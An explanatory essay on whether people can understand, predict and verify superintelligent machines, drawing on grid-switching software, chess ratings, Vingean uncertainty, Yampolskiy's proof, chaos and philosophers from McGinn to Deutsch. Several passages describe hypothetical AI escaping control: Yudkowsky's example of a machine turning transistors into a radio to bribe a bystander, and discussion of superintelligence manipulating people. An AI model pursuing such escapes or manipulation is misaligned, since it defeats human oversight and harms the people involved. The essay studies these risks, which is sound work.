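# Understanding and depending on machines far more intelligent than people

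## What it means to understand a machine, its answers and the world it changes

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The prospect of one raises the question of what happens to human understanding when machines reason better than people and the results reshape the science, medicine and power supply that people live with. Philosophers, computer scientists and engineers have each worked on parts of this question. Some ask what anyone can know about a mind stronger than their own, or whether people can check and learn from answers they could never have found. Others study dependence, including the skills people lose when they hand over a kind of thinking and the fear that they would end up living like children in the care of machines.

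Power grids are a convenient first case because the machines are already at work there and the physics is long established. A transmission grid is a mesh of high-voltage lines that meet at substations. When too much power flows through one line, the operator can pay some plants to produce less and others more, or can throw switches inside the substations to reroute the current. Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the size of the grid, and operators mostly find good ones by experience. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a program that changes layouts at random, scores tens of thousands of them a second on a simplified model of the current, keeps a varied set of the best and tests some of those in a fuller simulation. Operators at two European grid companies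 are evaluating it. The Dutch operator TenneT has a tool with a similar purpose. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) reports that the tool's switching plans improve significantly on the ones operators already knew, and according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), even simple plans could cut congestion on the lines by 10 to 20 percent.

Suppose such a program proposes splitting a substation that nobody had thought of touching. The simulation shows that this would remove the overload. The operator throws the switches and the next day passes without trouble, but none of the engineers can say why that substation mattered. This is a mild case, because someone with a free week could probably trace the effect through the equations.

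Even so, there are several things the engineers might be failing to understand. One is the machine's reasoning, the process that led to the proposal. Here they are well off: random changes, a score, survival of the best, and the code is public. (Had a trained neural network made the proposal, they would know the arithmetic and rather little about what it amounted to.)

Understanding the answer means knowing why this layout relieves that line. Knowing how the program found the layout is not enough. "The program tried a million layouts and this one scored best" may be a true account of where the proposal came from, but it does not explain why the current moved. An engineer can also see the reason from the layout itself, without knowing whether a program, a colleague or a lucky guess produced it.

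The last thing to understand is the surroundings that many such answers together produce. Viebahn and colleagues hope their tool will find spare capacity, so that TenneT can schedule maintenance and connect new customers. If it does this well for ten years, the grid may include factories and solar parks that it can accommodate only while the tool keeps finding layouts for them. Westerbeck and colleagues also note that heavy switching moves a grid away from the fully meshed state that operators know well. Other programs act on the same kind of network. Steiner's *Swissgrid Control Room* describes an in-house AI system for deploying the reserve power that keeps the Swiss grid at 50 hertz. Even if each evening's plan made sense to somebody, there might be nobody who understood what the grid had become.

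### Four abilities that come apart

People use "understand" for at least four abilities: predicting what will happen, verifying that an answer is correct, explaining why it is correct, and steering the outcome toward what they want. These abilities often occur together, so it is easy to take one as proof of another.

A person may be able to predict, check, control or explain something without being able to do all four. A sailor with a tide table can predict high water to the minute without knowing how the moon affects it, and cannot change it. Someone who has forgotten a lock's combination can check a suggested number in a second, but could not have predicted it and cannot explain why it is the right one. Most adults can steer a bicycle, but few could predict that a right turn begins with a slight turn of the wheel to the left. Many also make mistakes when they try to explain how the pedals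 drive the bicycle forward, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports from the work of the psychologist Frank Keil. A fire investigator can explain a house fire by pointing to the wiring, long after it is too late to predict the fire or put it out.

The grid engineers can verify a plan by simulating it. They can also steer to some extent, because TenneT's tool narrows its results to about 20 or 30 plans a day and a person chooses among them. They could not have predicted the plan and cannot explain it. Whether that is good enough depends on what might go wrong. The program that Westerbeck and colleagues built checks for overloads but leaves short circuits and dynamic stability to the operators, in a planning window of 45 minutes in Germany and less in Belgium. An engineer who does not know why a layout works would find it hard to guess which unchecked properties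 it has made worse.

The researcher speaking in Edge's *Learning By Thinking* gives one reason why people explain things that have already happened, arguing that the effort to explain is crucial to how they later predict and intervene. Some builders of grid software seem to agree. LF Energy writes in its description of a project called AINETUS that operators need to know why an AI system recommends something and the recommendation's confidence level.

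### Knowing and understanding

Philosophers usually contrast understanding with knowing that something is true, and the ability closest to what they mean by understanding is explaining. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) uses the example of a child who hears from a parent that faulty wiring burned the house down. The child knows the cause and can repeat it, but can't explain how wiring starts a fire. People can easily pass on facts like this one at a time, whereas understanding concerns how the facts depend on each other.

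The philosopher Alison Hills has an influential account of what the child lacks. She argues that understanding why something is so involves a group of abilities she calls cognitive control. These are following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, drawing the conclusion from the reasons, and doing the same when the case changes a little. In her example, someone accepts on another's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. The grid engineers would be in the same position if they could only repeat the software vendor's explanation that the split makes the northern route harder for the current to take. To understand it, they would also need to be able to say whether the trick would still work if a second line were lost, or at the next substation along.

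Sullivan, in *Understanding*, agrees that abilities like these belong to understanding, but holds that they are of the same kind as the abilities in ordinary knowledge. Even to know that a traffic light is red, a driver has to be someone who would have noticed had it been green. The distinction matters because skills are hard to teach just by telling. If understanding is a skill, then a machine that produces a correct explanation has not yet given anyone understanding, and people will have to practise. If it is closer to ordinary knowledge, a good enough sentence might be sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that tends to support the second view: one person asks why another is late, the other says "traffic", and the first understands. That one word was enough because the listener already knew about roads and rush hours, and such prior knowledge seems to be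 the condition that matters on either view. A sentence can convey less when a machine's concepts are further from those its listeners already have.

A rival account begins with memory. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for a logic exam so as to write it down as fast as possible. Had he forgotten one step in the middle, he would have been lost. A seasoned logician remembers much less (the plan of the proof, the rules of the system, how induction works) and rebuilds the rest when needed. For Wilkenfeld, that is what understanding consists in: a small, accurate kernel, and the ability to generate from it the information one needs. The measure comes from a statistical method called minimum description length, which looks for the hypothesis *H* about some data *D* that makes this sum as small as possible:

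L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*)

The first term is the length of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of what we must still write down about the data once we have the hypothesis. A sequence of a million alternating zeros and ones can be described in a few words, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

The student with the memorised proof fails both Hills's standard and Wilkenfeld's. The two accounts differ more over the engineers. On Hills's view, the problem is something they cannot yet do. On the compression view, the problem may lie in the layout itself. If it works because forty small effects happen to add up, there may be no kernel shorter than the calculation, in which case more training will not help. Wilkenfeld counts only compression that a person could use. A rule about patterns in strings of symbols might let a computer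 store a proof compactly without helping a person understand it. So it seems that a machine could have a short, accurate kernel for some part of the world that no human could use.

On both accounts, understanding is a matter of degree, and Wei builds a formal logic around that. A child who says the sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around understands well enough for a classroom but not for an astrophysics seminar, even though the child knows the same thing in both places. In Wei's logic, the lowest level of understanding requires an explanation, and the everyday level also requires an explanation of why the first one explains. Asking whether people understand a machine's answer is therefore of little use without saying how well they need to understand it. A workable definition that keeps most of what Hills and Wilkenfeld want is that to understand is to grasp why something is so, well enough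 to explain it, apply it to new cases and say when it would fail.

Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do, as conspiracy theories show, and a worse one when machines write the explanations. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry about AI-written safety documents that look coherent when nobody behind them understands the system. They want the person who approves an AI system to show that they can reason about the safety argument, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. Their proposed tests include defending the argument without automated help and finding the flaw in a plausible piece of machine output. They have not yet tried these tests on anyone.

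No decision-maker could pass on every point. Everyone relies on other people's judgment for some beliefs they cannot check themselves, as patients do with pharmacologists. This is called epistemic dependence. Barrett and colleagues accept it as long as the decision-maker can say what role the unexamined part plays and why its makers deserve trust. They also ask for a list of everything the decision-maker does not understand, noting whether the decision depends on each item. What the engineers don't know about their substation hardly matters for one night's switching with a simulation at hand, but it matters more if the company is about to promise a factory a connection.

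### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Before any machine could justify the worry, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people might understand their machines too late to control them. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) grants that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they can build. But as machines learn, Wiener argued, their designers lose sight of the steps by which the machines reach conclusions. His example was the checkers programs of the day, which learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours. Because people work more slowly than such machines, they may find a mistake only after it has done damage. The owner of an automatic bottle factory, for instance, could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

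In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then depend on the machine to learn how to control it, and it is hard to see how they could check what it told them.

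Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had not followed the thought to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge, a science fiction writer, reported that others in the field had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than themselves. (Vingean uncertainty, a narrower version of this difficulty, is named after him.) He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence that Wiener's argument about speed does not separate. A human-like mind that runs very fast is "weakly" superhuman, and a patient reader could in principle catch up with it. "Strong" superhumanity would be a difference in quality. To illustrate this, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

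The comparison with a dog assumes that a superintelligence would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, which is disputed. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* offers a less extreme comparison, in which an eleventh-century reader looks at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. That reader might not recognise the drawing as a way to cool a room even if told so in advance. Unlike the dog, the reader would presumably benefit from a few years of physics lessons.

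### What is already practical

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Late in 2026, AI systems surpass the best people at some kinds of intellectual work and still trail them at others. They act on their own for long stretches, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and no person has read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI in November 2026. Mathematicians therefore already have to work with a correct answer that nobody understands, and anyone who deploys one of these systems has to decide how far to trust reasoning they can follow only in part. The use of machine answers to shape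 the world around people is at an earlier stage. The first version of TenneT's tool covered nine substations, and a human operator still picked the plan.

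## Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

When a machine becomes better than people at some task, people lose at least some of their ability to predict what it will do. The usual argument for this comes from chess. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Expected Creative Surprises* that if a weak player could predict Garry Kasparov's move in every position, they could play as well as Kasparov by making the moves they predicted. Weak players can't play that well, so there must be positions in which they can't predict his move.

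Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one when a task is too complicated for perfect play. To build Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves. One commenter objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue perfectly by working through its calculations on paper. That is true given an absurd amount of time, but the person would only be doing the computer's calculations by hand, and the rule is about what people can predict without a machine's help.

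Many moves remain easy to predict. Even a beginner can be fairly sure that Kasparov will not make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes a statistical model that estimates how likely a player is to choose each move, given the player's rating and how the move compares with the alternatives. Its main principle is that a player's agreement with a computer means much less when one move stands out than when many moves are nearly equal. Players' moves are surprising mostly when the choice is hard. Predicting Kasparov exactly would take more than his skill, because the predictor would also have to reproduce his mistakes.

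### Why the result is easier to predict than the moves

Although the weak player cannot name Kasparov's moves, there is little doubt about who will win. Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect this score per game, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Under the Elo formula, two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 70 points lower than the opponent still has an expected score of about 0.4, so the result is hard to predict. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. At 800 points it is 1/101, or about 0.01, equivalent to one win or two draws in a hundred games.

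The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, is slightly harsher. It gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.08 at a rating gap of 400 points and zero beyond 735. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players* reports that since October 2025 the federation has used the full gap for players rated 2650 or higher, instead of capping it at 400 points. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing someone rated 1900. The grandmaster gains nothing for a win, because the expected score was already 1, and loses 5 points for a draw and 10 for a defeat.

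The player rated 1900 can be just as sure of losing, but still cannot predict the moves that the opponent will win with. If the gap widens, the player will be surprised by more of the opponent's moves but fewer of the results. Vingean uncertainty is the combination of being unable to predict a stronger agent's actions and being confident of their result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of how the editor John Campbell replied "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" when Vinge tried to sell a story about the first human with amplified intelligence.

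The stronger player can be expected to win from a fair start, but a large enough handicap can outweigh a large difference in skill. According to *Just how good are modern chess computers*, by 2016 almost a decade had passed since any human had won a single game against a top program. Yet a 2020 headline in the *'AI chess' directory* records that grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 when Komodo started without one of its knights.

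Yudkowsky's thought experiment shows how odd this kind of knowledge is. For each chess position, he writes down the probability he gives to each of Kasparov's possible moves, and a computer then picks its move at random using those probabilities. His forecasts for the computer and Kasparov are always the same, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. He groans when Kasparov makes a move he thought very unlikely, but is pleased when the computer makes the same move, because it has probably blundered.

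This can happen only because nobody can follow every line of play to the end. Someone who could would already know where each surprising move led. For everyone else, the move itself carries information. Deep Blue chooses a move because it rates that move above all the others, including the one a spectator thought best, so when the choice looks strange, the likeliest explanation is that the move is better than it looks. (Unpredictability alone is no sign of skill, of course. A player who picks legal moves with dice is hard to predict too, and will lose.)

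### Options nobody thought of

An observer can list the legal moves in chess, but outside a game an agent may have options that never occurred to the people watching it. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't physically knock the board over.

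An agent can be uncontainable without being more intelligent than people if it searches possibilities that they find hard to handle. The grid program that changes substation layouts at random is probably an example. It surprises engineers because it tries so many layouts, but nobody would call it more intelligent than they are.

People often understand why an option works once they see it, even if it takes them a little while, as with move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. *Strong uncontainability* describes a strong form of cognitive uncontainability, in which someone could hear an agent's exact strategy and still not expect it to succeed unless they also learned further facts about the world.

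The usual example is an eleventh-century reader given the blueprint for an air conditioner. Suppose this reader is told that the machine squeezes a vapour until it is hot, lets it lose that heat outdoors, then lets it expand and turn cold inside the house. The reader would understand a plan to cool the house by running river water through the living room, but a plan that begins by making something hot would seem wrong. The reader doesn't know that pressure and temperature are related, or that electricity can drive a compressor. After seeing the machine work, the reader would soon accept that the plan was good, but still not know why.

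It is unclear how often a superintelligence would put people in the householder's position. One reason to expect it is that people in the eleventh century had the same brains as people today and lacked only our knowledge. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know all the relevant laws of nature. Some subjects also seem to contain many undiscovered methods. Human psychology is the usual example, because the tricks people have found for influencing each other were often surprising. Other subjects are understood well enough to rule some things out. For example, nobody expects even a superintelligence to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

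Physics lessons could have supplied the facts the householder lacked. The example is therefore good evidence that a strategy can be unrecognisable in advance, but weak evidence that any strategy would remain so after patient explanation. The second claim concerns the permanent limits of the human mind.

Games that people can play perfectly are at the other extreme. Anyone who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses can force a draw, however intelligent the opponent is. *Rich domain* places games and settings on a scale that runs from noughts and crosses as pure logic, through chess and Go, to the internet and the real world. Noughts and crosses played on a real computer is much further along this scale than the same game on paper. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine makes some of its transistors work as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars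 to punch its opponent in the face.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the chess argument into a general proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
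4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false.

The contradiction arises only if the person can predict every decision. The proof doesn't rule out predicting ninety-nine decisions out of a hundred, because the agent's superior intelligence might show only in the hundredth. Yampolskiy accepts this. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and says that people may still do better than random guessing.

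Being able to predict a system's decisions also does not necessarily make someone as smart as the system. A person with a second copy of it could run the copy first and see what the original was about to do, without becoming any smarter. The proof holds only if we say that the copy is doing the predicting, or that the person and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence. Like Vinge's principle, the proof is about people working unaided.

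Yampolskiy's argument does not rule out predicting outcomes. He notes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could not foresee specific decisions but did predict that their systems would try to win. The argument also fails for noughts and crosses, because a person can match a superintelligence at that game without being its equal at anything else, so no contradiction follows. The person can predict a draw and list every safe reply, though perhaps not which of two equally safe replies the machine will pick.

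Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, but the proof doesn't seem to support so strong a conclusion. To call a system safe, people would need to know that it will never do certain things, and they can sometimes rule out a whole class of actions without being able to predict any single one. A beginner, for example, can be sure that Kasparov won't allow an immediate checkmate without knowing which move he will play. Whether anyone could do this for a superintelligence acting in the world is a much harder question, which the proof doesn't settle.

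Alfonseca and colleagues challenged such guarantees more directly in 2021, using the theory of computation. They argued that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program is safe to run. A program might do harm if and only if some other computation stops, and no procedure can tell in general whether a computation will ever stop. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning rules out a general test for whether a program behaves like a calculator. People can still build reliable calculators because they only need to be sure about the one they are building.

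Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that prediction may be impossible for another reason. They assume that no intelligent system can know with certainty how its own deliberation will come out before it has deliberated. They argue that there can therefore be no fairly simple method of predicting whether a system would do harm, because a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself and know the answer in advance. They admit that this argument is less rigorous than the result about computation. The assumption also looks too strong. In one of their examples, a person is deciding between pasta and ratatouille for dinner, and that person can already be quite certain of not choosing something inedible, even without knowing which dish it will be.

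### Knowing what the agent is trying to do

In chess, much of our confidence in the outcome comes from knowing that the opponent wants to win. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* uses the example of a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport without being able to predict a single turn. This prediction requires him to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city. If he is wrong about what the friend wants, the friend will use the same skill to take him just as reliably to the wrong place.

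A commenter on the essay objects that this isn't so remarkable, since nobody can predict a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another commenter gives what seems the right answer. The chances of the pinball going left or right at each point are enough to work out where it will finish, but the chances of Kasparov making each move aren't enough to predict that he will win, because the computer that picks its moves at random with the same probabilities loses. One also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win. This kind of prediction can work even when the thing being predicted isn't very intelligent, as a third commenter's example of a thermostat shows. When it is set to 20 degrees, nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and the number of guests, but the temperature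 of the room is easy to predict.

*Vingean Agency* describes an observer, Bob, who believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. As far as he can tell, she makes no mistakes that he could use to predict her, so he can only reason from what she wants. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob should conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. If Bob later came to know more than Alice, he could start to predict her turns directly and would no longer have to rely on her goals to understand her. The uncertainty therefore depends on what Bob knows relative to Alice, and a cleverer observer might find her quite predictable.

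All this assumes that Bob knows about the cheese. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting an AI system from its goals may be circular. If a system's goals are just a summary of how it tends to behave, people can't know the goals without already having predicted the behaviour. If the system acquired its goals in training, people may be mistaken about them. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth might really have learned to like red floors, and start painting the ground when somebody gives it red paint. Writing the goals in by hand would solve the problem, because people would then know them, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a fantasy for the kind of system likely to reach general intelligence.

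The charge of circularity goes a little too far. Kasparov's past wins are only behaviour, but they are a good reason to expect him to win the next game. The robot example shows that such evidence carries over only to similar situations, and a system that can do things nobody thought of will eventually face a new one. The grid engineers have more to base a prediction on, because their program's goal is a score that people wrote down. But while knowing the score gives them reason to expect fewer overloads, it gives them no reason to expect anything about short circuits, which the score leaves out.

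People who don't know an agent's final goal may still be able to predict some of its behaviour. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine and recognise its superconducting cables as a way to carry power, without any idea what the power is for. Yampolskiy quotes a comment by Nick Bostrom, who expects that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would let people predict some of their behaviour. Such predictions concern means that would serve almost any goal, and they give little indication of whether people would like the result.

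### What a stronger agent cannot predict

Even if we know an agent's goal and skill, we can't predict the result when the world itself is too unpredictable. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a case in which the limit on prediction is surprisingly low. Its model includes only the three round bumpers near the top of the table, arranged in a triangle, and leaves out friction and slope. Each bumper has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 cm. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing among them for as long as possible.

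Suppose two balls approach a bumper on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the bumper is round, they strike it at slightly different angles, differing by at least *d*/*R*. A bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave in directions at least 2*d*/*R* apart. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next bumper, the distance between them has grown to at least

(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*

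Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by five. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so the ball might hit the next bumper in the centre or miss it completely. A finer starting measurement wouldn't solve this, because in quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

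More precise measurements would extend the prediction only slightly. A machine that measured the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for only three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more finely, to about the width of an atom, would add eight or nine more. Systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially like this are called chaotic, and the weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the place are more accurate. They add that the overall statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the exact course of events is not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in those statistics that people have missed.

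Heninger concludes that an agent that cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. His own account of good pinball players suggests otherwise, or at least that they can work around the problem. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that brings it back, and keep it away from the bumpers. A reply to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the general point that intelligence is for steering events, and that an intelligent agent will steer away from situations it can't predict. An agent that can act again after each bounce also doesn't need to predict twelve bounces ahead.

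Chaos therefore limits a superintelligence most when it has to act early and cannot correct its course later. If it could only forecast, and not adjust as it went, it might fail to bring rain on a particular afternoon next year, however clear the goal. It is less certain how much chaos limits control over people. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But AI Impacts, in notes from the same investigation, allows that people might be controllable even if they are not predictable. Just as a thermostat can control a room's temperature without forecasting the weather, a persuader who can watch each reaction and adjust does not need to forecast the whole conversation.

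## Whether some things are beyond human understanding

A few physics lessons would have let the eleventh-century householder understand the air conditioner. Some philosophers think there are also truths that no lessons could teach people, because human minds cannot form the ideas or follow the reasoning required. If so, a superintelligence might have an explanation that it could never pass on to people. Other thinkers hold that people can come to understand anything that has an explanation, and that a stronger mind would only understand it sooner.

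### Minds with fixed limits

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called the first possibility cognitive closure. He defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. A mind with such a limit may still notice that it is missing something. McGinn imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain why ice melts, though it might wonder about this all its life.

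McGinn believes people are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain why brains have experiences, and he sees two ways to look for it. People can attend to their own experiences, but they can't learn from this how experiences depend on brain cells. Or they can examine the brain, but their senses only show them things arranged in space, and no arrangement seems to explain why anyone feels anything. He thinks reasoning from what they observe won't help either, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical properties.

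More intelligence would not help. McGinn writes that our descendants would still be stumped, however large their frontal lobes were, if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, says that people may be "smart in the wrong way". By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that thought as people do but a million times faster would also be stumped.

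Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses having a true theory with finding it intuitive. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how particles behave, although nobody finds it natural that a particle could be in two places at once. People might have a true theory of consciousness and be just as bewildered by it. This seems right as far as it goes, because someone who can explain quantum mechanics, apply it to new cases and say where it would fail understands a good deal of it, however strange it feels.

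But McGinn also argued that nobody would ever arrive at the theory. Part of his reason is that scientists form new concepts by extending what they observe, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. Yet physicists arrived at the concept of quantum states, which don't resemble anything anyone has seen. He adds that even freer kinds of inference would never lead from physical data to the missing property. That claim is hard to assess without knowing what physics will one day include.

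The linguist Noam Chomsky argues from biology that some questions are beyond human understanding. He divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) regards the existence of mysteries as a truism. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also stop it from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to have limits for the same reason. No amount of training will get a rat through a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers. A mystery for one species may be simple for another, and a differently structured intelligence might wonder why people can't find answers that it finds easy.

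This makes it likely that the human mind has limits of some kind, but it doesn't show where they are or how much they restrict what people can know. Chomsky himself mentions that people lack the navigating abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match them with instruments.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues by analogy that there may be things humans can never conceive of. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reports that he considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never conceive of some things that other adults can. Nagel suggests that there might likewise be beings who can conceive of things we never will. Edward thinks the analogy explains why this view comes naturally but doesn't answer anyone who has reasons to reject it.

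His own example is more useful. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players show on the board that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child can't follow, and tests show that the child will only ever follow simpler cases. Yet the child knows what kings, moves and checkmate are. So a mind can have every concept in an explanation and still be unable to understand the explanation.

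### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, rejects permanent limits on human understanding. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If brains lack something that no machine could supply, Rees is just claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the myth of Persephone.

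The point about speed and memory comes from the theory of computation. A pocket calculator that can only add and multiply will never sort a list of names, however fast it runs. But a machine needs only a few basic operations, a memory and the ability to follow a program to be universal, which means that it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Further operations may make it faster, but they don't let it compute anything new. Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is a form of computation, so human brains can think anything that an artificial mind can, subject only to limits of speed and memory that technology can equalise.

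If universality is a threshold of this kind, the comparison with apes fails. Apes would be on one side with the calculator and people on the other with the laptop. A superintelligence might be a supercomputer, but it would have no further threshold to cross. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that even an ape could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire its neurons precisely enough. In his view, apes lack the program. He believes our ancestors were able to think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but produced almost nothing new, because they used the ability to copy their elders faithfully.

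The threshold is a conjecture, though, and it is hard for people to test. A rat in a prime-number maze presumably doesn't suspect that arithmetic exists. One participant in the online discussion points out that if there were something humans couldn't think of, they could at most notice that they were confused.

It is also doubtful that being able to compute something means being able to understand it. Another participant remarks that, with endless time and paper, one could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too large to write down, without understanding the result in any useful sense. Universality guarantees that a person could carry out each step of a superintelligence's reasoning by hand, but the child in Edward's example could also follow a chess program line by line and would still not see why the game was over.

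Deutsch would probably answer that the child needs better software. When Patel asked him about American adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, Deutsch said that, unless they had brain damage, they could learn even quantum computing if they wanted it enough to take in the surrounding culture. He compared this to how some of his relatives learned new languages when they had to migrate. The theory of computation doesn't support such a large claim about teaching.

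Deutsch's exception for brain damage brings him closer to Nagel, since both accept that some minds, as they are, can't understand certain things. If such a brain were repaired or extended, Deutsch would say that a human being now understands, whereas Nagel, as Edward reads him, would no longer count a dramatically improved person as one of us.

Chomsky objects to Deutsch that progress could continue forever and still leave some things out of reach, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek. This is a fair reply to the claim that people will never run out of new explanations, but it doesn't answer the argument from computation, because a universal computer can perform every possible computation.

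As for Persephone, the Greeks told her story to explain the winter, whereas McGinn isn't offering his unknown property as an explanation. He thinks it is as natural as whatever links the liver to bile. Deutsch has a stronger case if we take him to be warning people against giving up. In the seventeenth century, John Locke concluded that the true science of matter was forever beyond human reach, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. (Chomsky reads the same history differently. In his view, physicists never came to find gravity conceivable, and settled for intelligible theories about a world that wasn't.)

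### A few decades and four things in mind

Universality assumes as much time and memory as the computation needs. People have only decades to think and a very small working memory, which holds whatever they are thinking about at the moment. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that working memory holds about four items.

A person who took one step of reasoning every second, sixteen hours a day, for sixty years would take about 1.3 billion steps. If an explanation depended on how thirty yes-or-no conditions combine, with no shortcut, it would have about 1.1 billion cases, and the person could just get through them at one case per step. A thirty-first condition would double the number of cases, leaving about two-fifths of them unchecked after sixty years.

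Deutsch allows for such cases. He told Patel that some travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he sees these as limits only of speed and memory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that differences in the amount of computation tasks require can be large enough to amount to differences in kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Both tasks are finite, so a philosopher who asks only what is possible in principle would treat them alike.

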